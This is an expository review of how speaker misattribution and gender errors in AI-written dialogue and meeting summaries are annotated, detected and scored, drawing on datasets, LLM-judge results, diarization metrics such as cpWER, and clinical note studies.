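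Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, counted by sentence. Their dataset, DiaSumFact, has 1,340 sentences from summaries of chats and meetings. Annotators found errors in 33.3% of the sentences about chats and 41.9% of those about meetings, and sorted them into six classes. The examples below come from a chat in which Lucas is waiting at an airport for Vanessa, who needs a new ticket:

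| Class | What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | Who or what took part | Vanessa is waiting at the airport. |
| Predicate | The action | Lucas emailed the airport. (He phoned.) |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | Lucas is waiting at the train station. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | Vanessa wants a ticket for "themselves". |
| Link | The relation between two statements | Vanessa will book the 9:45 flight because students are returning. |
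| Other | Anything else | |

In DiaSumFact, a swapped speaker usually counts as an entity error, but so does any other wrong participant or object, so DiaSumFact doesn't give a rate for speaker misattribution. Wang and colleagues' counts of subject and object errors don't give one either. Newer work has not settled on a category either. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026) groups role confusion with inconsistent references under "entity drift".

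The DiaSumFact annotators worked in six pairs. Before they discussed their differences, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 on whether a sentence had an error, but only from 0.25 to 0.44 on the class of error. The researchers also adapted two automatic detectors from work on ordinary documents. These did badly, with an average F1 of about 0.25 across the six classes.

All these figures are now out of date. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that human-written summaries were by far the most accurate, but in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human-written reference summaries scored below even the weakest small language model in the comparison.

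### Ten types of error

Ramnath and colleagues' dataset, DIAL-SUMMER, does give speaker errors their own categories. Five of its ten types concern whole turns and who is speaking. The other five concern what somebody said within a turn. Here they are, with examples based on Robin's visit:

| Type | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Turns and speakers** | | |
| Wrong turn sequence | Turns appear in the wrong order | Robin asked about a brace, and then Dr Lee asked how long the knee had hurt. |
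| Missed turn | The summary skips a whole turn | Robin's question about a brace is missing. |
| Speaker misattribution | The summary swaps or confuses speakers | Dr Lee asked whether a brace would help. |
| Speaker identity bias | The summary assumes a speaker's gender, race or other identity | Dr Lee said she would see Robin again. |
| Viewpoint distortion | Something a speaker said appears as a fact | Robin takes ibuprofen most evenings. |
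| **Within a turn** | | |
| Wrong linking | Real details, wrongly joined | Robin's knee has hurt for three weeks. |
| Changed meaning | A different word or phrase alters the sense | Dr Lee said a brace would definitely help. |
| Extrinsic conversation | The summary reports something nobody said | Robin said the pain began with a fall. |
| Extrinsic context | The summary adds its own explanation | Robin asked about a brace, probably to get back to work sooner. |
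| Missed conversation | Any detail is missing | Dr Lee told Robin to come back in three weeks. (Only if it still hurts.) |

Viewpoint distortion is the least familiar of these. In the researchers' example, an assistant tells a user that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary states that the assistant began looking one up. The summariser cannot verify that it did, so the summary can safely report only that the assistant said it was looking.

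Viewpoint distortion means leaving the speaker out, rather than naming the wrong one as in speaker misattribution. This can make a summary false when the speaker is wrong. If Robin reports two weeks of knee pain but has really had it for a month, "Robin said it had hurt for two weeks" is true, but "Robin has had knee pain for two weeks" is not. Under a strict reading of the rule, "Robin works on a roofing crew" would also be an error, though not under most other schemes. Ramnath and colleagues accept that viewpoint distortion is a subjective error, harmless in casual use but a problem in, say, a record of a customer's call to a bank. They therefore leave it out of their hallucination count, along with the two types of omission.

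### What the annotators found

The researchers picked 200 conversations of at least four turns from a public collection of chats between people and an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, summarised each one in a paragraph. Removing eight poor examples left 192 summaries with 835 sentences. Two full-time annotators checked each summary for each type of error, marked the sentences at fault and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then broke ties and corrected mistakes, but they don't report how often the annotators agreed.

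Most types of hallucination affected roughly 15% to 30% of the summaries. Viewpoint distortion affected 20.8%, and 29.7% skipped at least one turn. Although 73.4% left out a detail, that is hardly a fault in a summary, and the researchers call this category unrealistically harsh.

They also report that 24% of the summaries had an error at the level of turns and speakers. This figure must exclude missed turns, which alone affected more than 24%. Speaker misattribution therefore affected at most 24% of the summaries, or 46 of them. Hallucinations within a turn affected 62%, and hallucinations of any kind affected 70.3%, so about 8% of the summaries had a swapped speaker or a wrong order but no other hallucination. Checking only the content of each turn would not have caught these errors.

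Speaker identity bias never occurred. Ramnath and colleagues suggest this may be because the speakers in these chats are called "Human" and "Assistant", which gives a model little reason to guess anyone's gender. They did see the error in a preliminary look at messenger chats between named people. These labels probably make misattribution less likely too, because two speakers with plainly different roles are easier to keep apart than six colleagues in a meeting.

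Viewpoint distortion tended to come at the start of a summary, because people often open a chat by explaining why they are asking, and the summary repeats the explanation as fact. Invented content tended to come at the end, where the model often added a closing comment. Swapped speakers mostly appeared in the middle. That last finding may mean little, because the researchers count three sentences of a five-sentence summary as the middle, so errors scattered at random would land there 60% of the time.

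### Can a language model spot a swapped speaker?

Ramnath and colleagues then gave four language models the definition of each error, with examples, and asked whether each sentence of a summary contained it. A summary counted as faulty if the model flagged any of its sentences. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries, where 50% is guessing:

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
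| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| Wrong linking | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

For speaker misattribution, three of the four models do clearly better than guessing, but not well enough to rely on. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries have a swapped speaker, and a model flags 71% of those 20 and passes 71% of the other 80. It will flag about 14 faulty summaries and 23 sound ones.

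The ranking of the top three means little because there are at most 46 faulty summaries. Catching one more raises balanced accuracy by at least 1.1 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is two summaries at most.

Even GPT-5 scores close to chance on changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept changes of wording that the annotators, who had fairly strict instructions, counted as errors. If so, the low scores partly reflect disagreement about what counts as an error. This explanation is less convincing for swapped speakers, since who asked a question is usually a matter of fact.

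The researchers also asked the models to find hallucinations in general. Listing the DIAL-SUMMER types in the prompt, instead of giving a basic definition, raised balanced accuracy from 65.4% to 68.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 67.2% for GPT-5, but lowered it from 64.4% to 61.0% for Llama. With 192 summaries, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. The closest newer results use errors that the researchers inserted deliberately.

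### Swapping speakers on purpose

A program can create a summary with a known error by swapping two names in a correct one. This saves the work of finding errors, and the program can make thousands of these summaries without an annotator.

FacEval, the test that Wang and colleagues built, uses such pairs to examine the summariser itself. It doesn't ask the model to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it can also score a summary that somebody else has written. For a summary S of a conversation D, with L words or pieces of words y₁ to y_L, the score is the average log probability:

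score(S | D) = (1/L) × Σ log P(y_t | y₁, …, y_(t−1), D)

Suppose a model gives "Robin asked whether a brace would help" a score of −0.9 and "Dr Lee asked whether a brace would help" a score of −1.1. The first sentence is correct and has the higher score, so the model passes on that pair. The final result is the share of pairs in which the correct version scores higher, and guessing would give 50%. The correct versions are human-written summaries and paraphrases of them. Besides names, FacEval alters pronouns, dates, numbers and other details, and it negates statements.

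| Model | Parameters | Prefers the right speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BART large | 400 million | 84.2% |
| BART base | 140 million | 79.5% |
| T5 base | 220 million | 79.9% |
| T5 small | 60 million | 69.7% |

T5 small did much better on altered pronouns (85.9%) and negations (82.1%) than on speakers, and T5 base showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of speakers is a major difficulty for these models.

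Whether FacEval measures faithfulness in practice is less certain. The researchers trained 164 models in eight series and tested whether FacEval could rank them. In half of the series, each model had less training data than the next. In the other half, a growing share of the training chats contained errors, and FacEval ranked those models almost perfectly. But the errors came from the same rules that produce the faulty summaries in the test, so a good result was likely. ROUGE-2 did nearly as well over all eight series, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 against FacEval's 0.96, so the results are weak evidence that FacEval detects swapped speakers.

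FacEval also measures which summary in a pair a model scores higher, not how often the model writes faulty summaries. A model could score the correct summary higher in every pair and still make errors when it generates its own.

Zhu and colleagues used a similar idea to check finished summaries. Their program, EnDeRanker, replaces a name in a summary sentence with other names from the conversation and has a language model score each version. If the original name ranks too low, the program reports an error. Across the six classes in DiaSumFact, it performed about as poorly as the adapted detectors.

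### From planted errors to natural ones

Lee and colleagues trained a model on summaries with planted errors to correct speakers, then tested it on real summaries. In one of their chats, Mike and Mary plan a visit to Mike's grandmother, and Mary offers to buy chocolate. A program corrupted the human-written summary by adding a speaker ("Mary and Mike will buy her some chocolate"), removing one, or replacing one ("Mike will buy her some chocolate"). They left half of the training summaries unchanged so that the model wouldn't learn to change everything. The model first predicted whether each summary needed a speaker added, removed or replaced, or no change, and then rewrote it accordingly.

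On planted errors, the model chose the right type of correction with an F1 of 0.93 to 0.94. It did much worse on BART's own mistakes, changing fewer than 10% of the summaries by the smaller version of BART, although the earlier manual check suggests that about 25% had speaker errors. Human judges preferred the new version in about 60% of the changed summaries and the old one in about 20%, so the model improved around 6% of all the summaries. If the 100 summaries checked by hand were typical, it corrected at most about a quarter of the natural speaker errors.

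A likely reason is that a summariser tends to confuse speakers where the conversation is confusing, as when Winnie calls herself Nanna, while a rule that swaps names does so in easy and hard passages alike. The rule can also produce a summary that is labelled faulty but is true, since swapping the names in "Molly and Anna are going to a concert" doesn't change the meaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FacEval covers only the kinds of error that their rules can make, and suggest collecting real summaries for people to annotate.

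A more recent test used a language model to plant the errors. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) built a judge on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score AI assistants' answers to questions about meetings. To test the judge, the researchers had GPT-5.2 insert one factual error into each of 239 answers the judge had rated highly, and supply a quotation from the transcript that proved the error wrong. The judge caught 93 of 95 swapped speakers (98%) but only 44 of 56 altered numbers (79%).

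The 98% measures only sensitivity, so it is not directly comparable with the balanced accuracy of 70.8% that GPT-5 reached on DIAL-SUMMER. A judge with that balanced accuracy could also catch 98% of swapped speakers if it wrongly flagged 56% of the correct summaries. Khairy and colleagues had selected answers that the judge had already rated well, so their test could not reveal false alarms. GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5, and a short answer is easier to check than a whole summary. It is therefore unknown how much of the difference comes from planting the errors.

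Planted swaps are most informative when a judge fails on them, because a judge that misses an obvious exchange of names is unlikely to catch a subtle one. Passing shows only that the judge can recognise the error when it is obvious. Planted swaps also do not measure how often summarisers make the error on their own.

### Newer evidence on natural errors

Khairy and colleagues also collected mistakes that the assistants made by themselves. A program asked three assistants questions about 20 meetings and used the judge's scores to predict which kinds of question were likely to lead to poor answers. It found 1,049 poor answers. A language model sorted them into eight categories, and speaker misattribution was the third largest, with 168 answers (16.0%).

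| Assistant | Poor answers, as a share of all answers | Misattribution, as a share of poor answers | Misattribution, as a share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 5.2% | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.3% | 19.5% | 3.0% |

The last column is the product of the other two. It suggests that the strongest of the three assistants confused speakers about a fifth as often as the weakest. The rates themselves don't apply to everyday use, because the program was searching for failures. They don't apply to summaries either, because a summary makes many statements and an answer may make only one. They also leave out any swapped speaker the judge missed.

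Another approach is to test systems on invented meetings and measure the real errors they make. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Otter.ai, a company that makes meeting notetakers, had a language model create fictional organisations, with staff, projects and decisions. The model then wrote their meetings, and a speech program read them aloud. Since the researchers know who took on each task, they can score a system's mistakes without annotators. The meetings are fairly lifelike. When people saw a short excerpt from one beside an excerpt from a real meeting, they picked out the artificial one 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

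The researchers tested two sets of models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on 238 of these meetings. The score is the share of action items (tasks that somebody agreed to do) that the system assigned to the right person:

| System | Recording only | With its own notes on earlier meetings | With voice samples, names, slides and emails as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and others) | 0.485 | 0.504 | 0.690 |
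| Google (Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro) | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.630 |

The two rows are not comparable, because the OpenAI system got credit for partly correct names and the Google system did not. Each system improved a lot, but with all the extra material about a third of the tasks were still assigned to the wrong person or to a wrong name.

A general faithfulness score can miss this kind of improvement. In an earlier run on 50 meetings, a language model rated the Google system's summaries slightly less faithful when the system had the extra material, even though every measure based on the known facts improved.

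The score for action items, however, doesn't distinguish between getting the right person's name slightly wrong and assigning the task to the wrong person. The OpenAI system assigned a task to "Bevan" with only the recording, and to "Devin" with its notes on earlier meetings. It gave the right name, Devon Ashby, only with the full material. A colleague reading the notes might well guess who "Devin" was, but would have no such clue if the task had gone to somebody else on the team. Software can also introduce a wrong name when it transcribes the recording, before any summarising starts.

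## How much of the speaker error starts in the transcript?

Many of the counts above come from written chats, where each message already carries the right name. Summaries of meetings and medical visits start from audio. A speech recognition program transcribes the words, and a diarization program works out who spoke when. Software then labels each stretch of words with a name or a tag such as "Speaker 1", and a language model summarises the resulting transcript. If a label is wrong, the transcript already contains the error before the model summarises it.

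*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a real meeting. One person said "I can explain it", a second said "Yeah", and a third asked whether the first had annotated the code nicely. The first replied that it had "a load of rubbish" in it. Google's speech recogniser merged all four turns into one, and the program that labels speakers assigned the whole passage to the second person. A summary of that transcript would probably credit the second person with what the other two said.

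### Checking against the transcript or the recording

Suppose the transcript of Robin's visit puts "Would a brace help?" under Dr Lee's name. The summary sentence "Dr Lee asked whether a brace would help" is then faithful to the transcript but wrong about the visit. An evaluator who has only the transcript will pass it. There are four possible cases:

| Transcript credits the question to | Summary credits it to | Check against transcript | Check against recording |
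| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin | Robin | Pass | Pass |
| Robin | Dr Lee | Fail | Fail |
| Dr Lee | Dr Lee | Pass | Fail |
| Dr Lee | Robin | Fail | Pass |

In the last case, the summariser attributes the question about a brace to the patient because the conversation makes that more likely, and the evaluator marks the correction as an error.

An evaluator would have to make both checks on the same summaries to find out how much of the speaker error starts in the transcript. None of the studies below reports doing this, so their evidence is indirect. Both kinds of error occur. He et al. found that even GPT-4o made subtle mistakes when it summarised a correct transcript.

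People who took part in the conversation can make the second check from memory. A tool by He and colleagues shows them a running summary during the meeting, so they can correct it if, for instance, it says Sara mentioned a risk when Rosa did. In tests where a language model simulated the participants, the tool cut speaker confusion by 53%. Part of that reduction came from a step that splits merged turns before anybody makes corrections.

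### Word error rate and cpWER

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate. A program compares the machine's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. The formula does not account for who spoke.

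A measure called cpWER (concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate) counts words placed under the wrong speaker as errors. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020), which describes a contest in transcribing dinner parties, introduced it. A program joins together everything each person said, then everything the machine put under each speaker label. It tries every way of pairing labels with people, counts the word errors for each, and keeps the lowest total.

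Here is a shortened piece of Robin's visit, in which the machine has every word right but has swapped the last two turns:

| Words | True speaker | Machine's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long has the knee been hurting? | Dr Lee | Speaker 1 |
| Two weeks. | Robin | Speaker 2 |
| Would a brace help? | Robin | Speaker 1 |
| It might. | Dr Lee | Speaker 2 |

All 15 words are correct and in order, so the word error rate is zero. For cpWER, the program first pairs Speaker 1 with Dr Lee and Speaker 2 with Robin. Dr Lee's words should end in "it might" but end in "would a brace help", which counts as two substitutions and two insertions. Robin's words have the reverse error, which counts as two substitutions and two deletions. This pairing gives 8 errors and the other gives 14. The program uses the lower count, so cpWER is 8/15, or 53%.

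Six words have the wrong speaker label. Each is missing from one speaker's words and extra in the other's, which would make 12 errors, but the program looks for the fewest changes, so it combines some missing and extra words into single substitutions. For this reason, von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* that the counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions are not a reliable measure of the number of speaker errors. They propose a second score, DI-cpWER, which estimates what cpWER would be if the speaker labels were right. The gap between the two scores measures the effect of speaker confusion. In the example, DI-cpWER is zero, so speaker confusion accounts for the entire 53%.

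cpWER cannot detect a consistent exchange of names. If the software had put all of Robin's words under "Dr Lee" and all of Dr Lee's under "Robin", the program would simply pair the labels the other way round and report zero errors. A summary of that transcript could get every speaker wrong.

Diarization also has its own measure, the diarization error rate, which is the time during which a program misses speech, reports speech where there is none, or picks the wrong speaker, divided by the total speaking time. A lower rate doesn't always mean a better transcript. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the top team in the CHiME-6 contest got its best transcripts from a setup with a worse diarization error rate. Joining short utterances across a pause adds false speech time but gives the recogniser more context. Getting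 the number of speakers wrong does much more damage, because the mistake carries over into the later steps.

### Keeping one identity across meetings

cpWER pairs speaker labels with speakers separately for each recording, so a system can call the same colleague Speaker 1 on Monday and Speaker 3 on Tuesday without worsening its score. This is harmless for the minutes of one meeting, but not for an assistant that has to report what someone promised over the past month.

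Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, therefore use SI-cpWER, short for "Speaker Identified cpWER". It pairs labels with people once for the whole collection, so a person who gets a new label in a later meeting adds errors. They tested eight systems on 129 office meetings with 12 speakers, first on the original recordings and then with added noise. A third test used two dinner parties, cut into pieces of about five minutes. Each system started without any voice samples and had to recognise people as they came back. These are the results for the four systems with the lowest average SI-cpWER:

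| System | 129 meetings, SI-cpWER | 129 meetings with noise, SI-cpWER | Dinner parties, SI-cpWER | Average SI-cpWER | Average cpWER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThyVoice | 34.89% | 51.27% | 55.24% | 47.13% | 46.90% |
| ElevenLabs | 36.13% | 53.89% | 74.22% | 54.75% | 40.47% |
| SE-DiCoW | 32.24% | 49.54% | 83.88% | 55.22% | 41.87% |
| PyannoteAI | 44.80% | 69.35% | 65.30% | 59.82% | 49.55% |

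ThyVoice has the lowest average, 47.13% against 54.75% for the next system. Vispute and colleagues built ThyVoice and also assembled its competitors, adding the same PyannoteAI voice-matching service to each one's transcripts. A competitor's poor score may therefore partly reflect that combination.

ThyVoice had the best overall average because of its results on the two dinner parties, which are a small sample. On the 129 meetings, the academic system SE-DiCoW did better than ThyVoice, both with and without noise.

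The ranking of the systems changes when each person has to keep one identity. ElevenLabs has the best average cpWER of all eight systems, but its error rate on the dinner-party recordings rose by 30 percentage points under that requirement. For the 12 people in the original meeting recordings, ThyVoice created 14 identities and PyannoteAI created 75. An assistant that looked up one person's promises under one of PyannoteAI's 75 labels could miss most of them.

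The same study shows that two transcripts with nearly the same word error rate can differ a lot in how well they keep speakers apart within a meeting. On the original recordings, ElevenLabs had a word error rate of 30.4% and Deepgram, another commercial system, had 31.7%, but their cpWER was 33.6% and 55.1%. Speaker errors therefore added about 3 points for ElevenLabs and 23 for Deepgram. These differences are approximate because plain word error rate can also penalise overlapping speech that a program has transcribed in a different but valid order.

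### Do transcript errors reach the summary?

Vispute and colleagues left the effect on summaries to future work. Cornell and colleagues had already tested this effect on transcripts from CHiME-8, a later contest in the same series. They measured the transcripts' errors with tcpWER, a stricter form of cpWER that doesn't match words too far apart in time. The systems' error rates ranged from about 11% to about 70%.

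The meetings averaged six minutes. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarised each transcript in about 200 words, with instructions to make clear who said what. GPT-4o then rated each summary against the correct transcript on several qualities, including consistency. The metrics UniEval (built on a smaller language model) and ROUGE compared the summaries with ones Gemini had written from the correct transcripts.

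The large differences between transcripts mostly disappeared in the summaries. Most differences in GPT-4o's ratings were within one standard error. Summaries made from transcripts with roughly half the words correct and under the right speaker were about as good as those made from transcripts with 80%.

Cornell and colleagues also damaged the correct transcripts on purpose:

| Damage | tcpWER | Clear drop in summary scores? |
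| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete half the words at random | 50% | Yes |
| Give every utterance a random speaker | 114% | None reported |
| Both | 101% | Yes |

The rate can exceed 100% because a word under the wrong speaker can count twice, as a deletion and an insertion.

Language models' ability to repair bad transcripts could plausibly explain the results for missing or misheard words, but not for random speakers. When every utterance has a random label, a summariser has little basis for identifying which numbered speaker made a proposal, as the instructions required. The summaries must have credited many statements to the wrong person or left speakers unnamed. If the scores still did not fall much, the most likely explanation is that wrong speakers barely affect them.

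The correlations across all the real systems and meetings also depend on the metric. The correlation between tcpWER and GPT-4o's consistency ratings was −0.54, so worse transcripts tended to lead to less consistent summaries. The correlation was −0.34 for ROUGE-1 and only −0.07 for UniEval's consistency score. In early trials without the instruction to name speakers, the summaries were so general that no metric showed an appreciable correlation, since a statement like "the team discussed the budget" cannot credit the wrong person.

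The test also left out mistakes in attaching names to voices that the software had otherwise kept apart. Before Gemini summarised a transcript, the researchers renumbered its speakers to match the correct transcript as closely as possible, which made the comparison fair but removed these mistakes.

### Medical visits

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) used recordings of 12 practice visits between medical students and people playing a patient with a set complaint. A physician typed out each recording by hand, listening at least three times, and a second physician checked the result. The researchers then had NotebookLM, a Google product that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time, transcribe the same recordings.

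In an average visit of 2,226 words and 206 turns, NotebookLM put 48 words (2.2%) under the wrong speaker. It missed a change of speaker or inserted a false one 15 times (7.3% of turns), and about five of those mistakes changed the meaning. The number of misattributed words ranged from 3 to 141 per visit.

Software that is good at words need not be good at speakers. In a trial on two of the visits, the researchers compared three products:

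| Product | Word errors | Words under the wrong speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NotebookLM | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| AssemblyAI | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Otter.ai | 18.5% | 8.9% |

They chose NotebookLM because they considered word errors more important. AssemblyAI would have been better for a study of speaker errors alone, although two visits are too few to rank the products.

Only 16% of the misattributed words came from overlapping speech. Visits with more turns had more misattributed words, with a correlation of 0.51. In a further test, pairs of people read six of the correct transcripts aloud near a better microphone, without overlap. The share of words attributed to the wrong speaker fell from 1.5% to 0.7%, so nearly half of the error remained.

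These figures are for transcripts, and Nolan and Burke didn't test how many of the five meaning-changing mistakes per visit would end up in a summary. All the visits also followed one clinical scenario and had only two speakers, whereas a real patient may bring a spouse or an interpreter.

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 users of the AI notetaker Abridge at the University of California, Irvine, including their accounts of errors it can make when more people are in the room. Besides the wrong pronouns and the mix-up over a spouse's transplant status mentioned earlier, they described drafts that included symptoms reported by someone other than the patient. Another draft included a discussion with a nurse who had come in to talk about chemotherapy orders for a different patient. One clinician said a draft presented the clinician's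 own diagnosis "as if the patient said it".

Interviews like these can identify kinds of error but can't measure how often they occur. The paper attributes its accounts of wrong histories to five clinicians, but each of them might have seen such a mistake once in hundreds of visits or every week. The 30 interviewees were volunteers from 99 people the researchers invited, nearly all of them frequent users. A clinician who corrects a draft also can't tell from it where an error began. The transplant error could have started with a wrong speaker label, or the summariser could have confused two people whom the transcript distinguished.

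Counting clinicians' corrections does not show how much of the speaker error starts in the transcript either. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from two notetakers with the finished versions of 200 notes at the same institution. In 63 of the 713 edited passages (8.8%), the clinician changed a name, pronoun, age or other identifying detail. That is a share of edited passages, not of all notes or sentences. The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts had been wrong. The figure also excludes any mistakes the clinicians missed.

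### Listening instead of reading

People who write reference summaries might do better to work from the recording if the transcript contains errors. *Speech vs. Transcript* (Sharma, Shon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether summaries written from audio differ from those written from a transcript. Professional annotators wrote four summaries of each of 1,002 two-minute excerpts from radio interviews, two from the audio and two from a correct transcript. No annotator both heard and read the same excerpt.

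Summaries written from the audio averaged 57 words, compared with 79 for those written from transcripts. The audio summaries also included fewer names and other specific details, probably because it is easier to look something up in a transcript than in a recording.

It is less clear which summaries were more accurate. UniEval gave the audio-based summaries a slightly higher score for factual consistency, 84.6 against 82.7 out of 100, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that working from audio leads to more consistent summaries. But when 15 people compared pairs of summaries for 30 of the excerpts, they judged the transcript-based one more consistent in 40% of comparisons and the audio-based one in 23%, with the rest tied. The raters could see the transcript, which may have led them to favour summaries that used its wording. UniEval's consistency score hardly changed in response to transcript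 errors in the meeting test, so a two-point difference on it is also weak evidence.

Sharma and colleagues also had annotators summarise about 100 of the excerpts from machine transcripts. These summaries were shorter than those from correct transcripts (74 words against 85) and matched fewer of the names and details in the source. UniEval's consistency score was almost the same (83.5 against 83.6). The excerpts were fairly easy to transcribe, because the researchers had excluded any with a word error rate above 25%.

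None of these comparisons scored whether a summary credited the right speaker. A listener can tell from the voice that Robin asked "Would a brace help?", but someone reading a mislabelled transcript can only infer it from context. That is a good reason to have annotators listen to the audio when they check for misattribution, but the study did not test how many more errors they would catch.

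## How is a wrong or assumed gender scored?

A transcript can have every word and speaker label right and still contain no evidence of anyone's gender. People in a conversation mostly refer to themselves as "I" and each other as "you", which have no gender in English. A summary is in the third person, so the program writing it has to choose between "he", "she", "they" and repeating the name.

### Record, link, compare

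To score the result, an evaluator first records what the source states about each participant's gender. The next step is to link every gendered word in the summary to a person, counting nouns and titles such as "husband" and "Mrs" as well as pronouns. The evaluator then compares each word with the record:

| The source gives | The summary uses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gender | The same gender | Correct |
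| A gender | A different gender | Gender mistake |
| A gender | "They", or only the name | Depends on the rules |
| No gender | A gendered word | Gender assumption |
| No gender | "They", or only the name | Correct |

In Robin's summary, this procedure finds one mistake ("He" for Robin) and one assumption ("She" for Dr Lee).

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same rule for any program that turns one text into another. The program may use neutral pronouns, no pronouns, or pronouns that fit the evidence in the original. It may not add a gendered pronoun that the original lacks, or change the gender of a gendered word.

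Researchers disagree about the third row of the table. Sitaram and colleagues count neutral language as misgendering if the system had access to the person's preferred gendered pronouns. Kotek and colleagues accept neutral language, but acknowledge that it can slight someone who has asked for "he" or "she". If "they" never counts as an error, a program that calls everyone "they" gets a perfect score, so evaluators should also report how often summaries avoid gender.

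The record can also come from outside the source. *MisgenderMender* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) gives the evaluator a profile of each person that lists their gender identity, pronouns and any former name. The actor Elliot Page's profile lists both "he" and "they", so either is correct, while "she" or Page's former name counts as misgendering.

### Linking a word to the right person

A summary might contain the sentence "Dr Lee told Robin that she had seen this injury before." If "she" refers to Dr Lee, the sentence contains an assumption about Dr Lee's gender. The pronoun has the right gender if it refers to Robin, but then the sentence contains a claim about her that nobody made.

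The number of errors can also depend on who a pronoun refers to. For example, a summary might say "Robin asked about a brace. He said it might help." If "He" refers to Robin, the second sentence has the wrong gender and the wrong speaker. If "He" refers to Dr Lee, the speaker is right and the only error is an assumed gender.

Human annotators also sometimes link a pronoun to the wrong person. Hossain and colleagues collected 3,790 social media posts, video comments and machine-written texts about 30 transgender or non-binary public figures, and paid annotators to mark misgendering. One annotator marked a post as misgendering Ezra Miller, who uses neutral terms, when the "she" in the post referred to somebody else. The researchers found enough errors of this kind to discard the first round of labels and rewrite the instructions. In the final labels, annotators agreed 87.4% of the time.

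The researchers also gave GPT-4 the profiles and asked it to find the misgendering. Its F1 was 0.85 on video comments, 0.63 on posts and 0.56 on machine-written text. The last figure is low partly because the researchers designed those texts to be difficult. GPT-4 is also now an old model. It sometimes linked pronouns to the wrong people or was confused by quotations. When it edited sentences that contained misgendering, 97% of its edits corrected the problem, which suggests that finding misgendering was harder for it than fixing it.

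Quotations need a separate rule. If a speaker in a meeting calls a colleague "he" and the summary quotes those words, the summary is faithful even if the colleague is a woman. The evaluator has to decide whether the score measures agreement with the conversation or the effect on the person named.

A neutral pronoun can cause a different error, in which a model mistakes one person for a group. Kotek and colleagues give an example in which a text introduces "Mr. Jackson next door" and then calls him "they". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned this into "the Jacksons". A check for gendered words would miss this error. In meeting minutes, the same misreading could assign one person's task to the whole team.

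### Names, titles and partners as evidence

Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as evidence of gender. Robin's statement "I'm the only woman on my roofing crew" is clear evidence. If another participant calls Robin "she," that is usually good evidence too, though the participant could be mistaken.

Names are harder to score because evaluators must decide whether a name is evidence of gender. If they accept it as evidence, a summary that calls someone named Molly "she" is correct. If they don't, the summary contains an assumption, though most readers wouldn't notice it. Sitaram and colleagues list guessing from traditionally gendered names as one cause of misgendering. People can easily make the same guess, as in the human-written summary that called Ola "her".

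Accepting names as evidence of gender also treats people unequally, because guesses are more accurate for some names than for others. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), which tested a meeting recap tool, reports that four participants saw the wrong pronoun used with their own names, and that this happened more often with non-Western names.

Kotek and colleagues tested other clues to gender, using 640 short English texts, averaging 66 words, in which the main person has a name, a job, a title or a family role. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text once as journalism and once as humour. Rewriting differs from summarizing, but both involve carrying a person's gender from one text to another.

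When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender and followed stereotypes, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

Errors were most frequent for people with titles such as "Mrs" or family roles such as "husband". How serious these errors are depends on what the evaluator accepts as evidence of gender. If a text mentions Mrs Thompson and uses no pronoun, "she" seems a reasonable reading of the title. But one of the texts uses "they" for Mrs Thompson throughout, and GPT-4o changed this to "she". An evaluator who accepts titles as evidence could pass the first case and still fail the second, because the original already used "they", so a single error rate for titles would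 hide the difference between the two cases.

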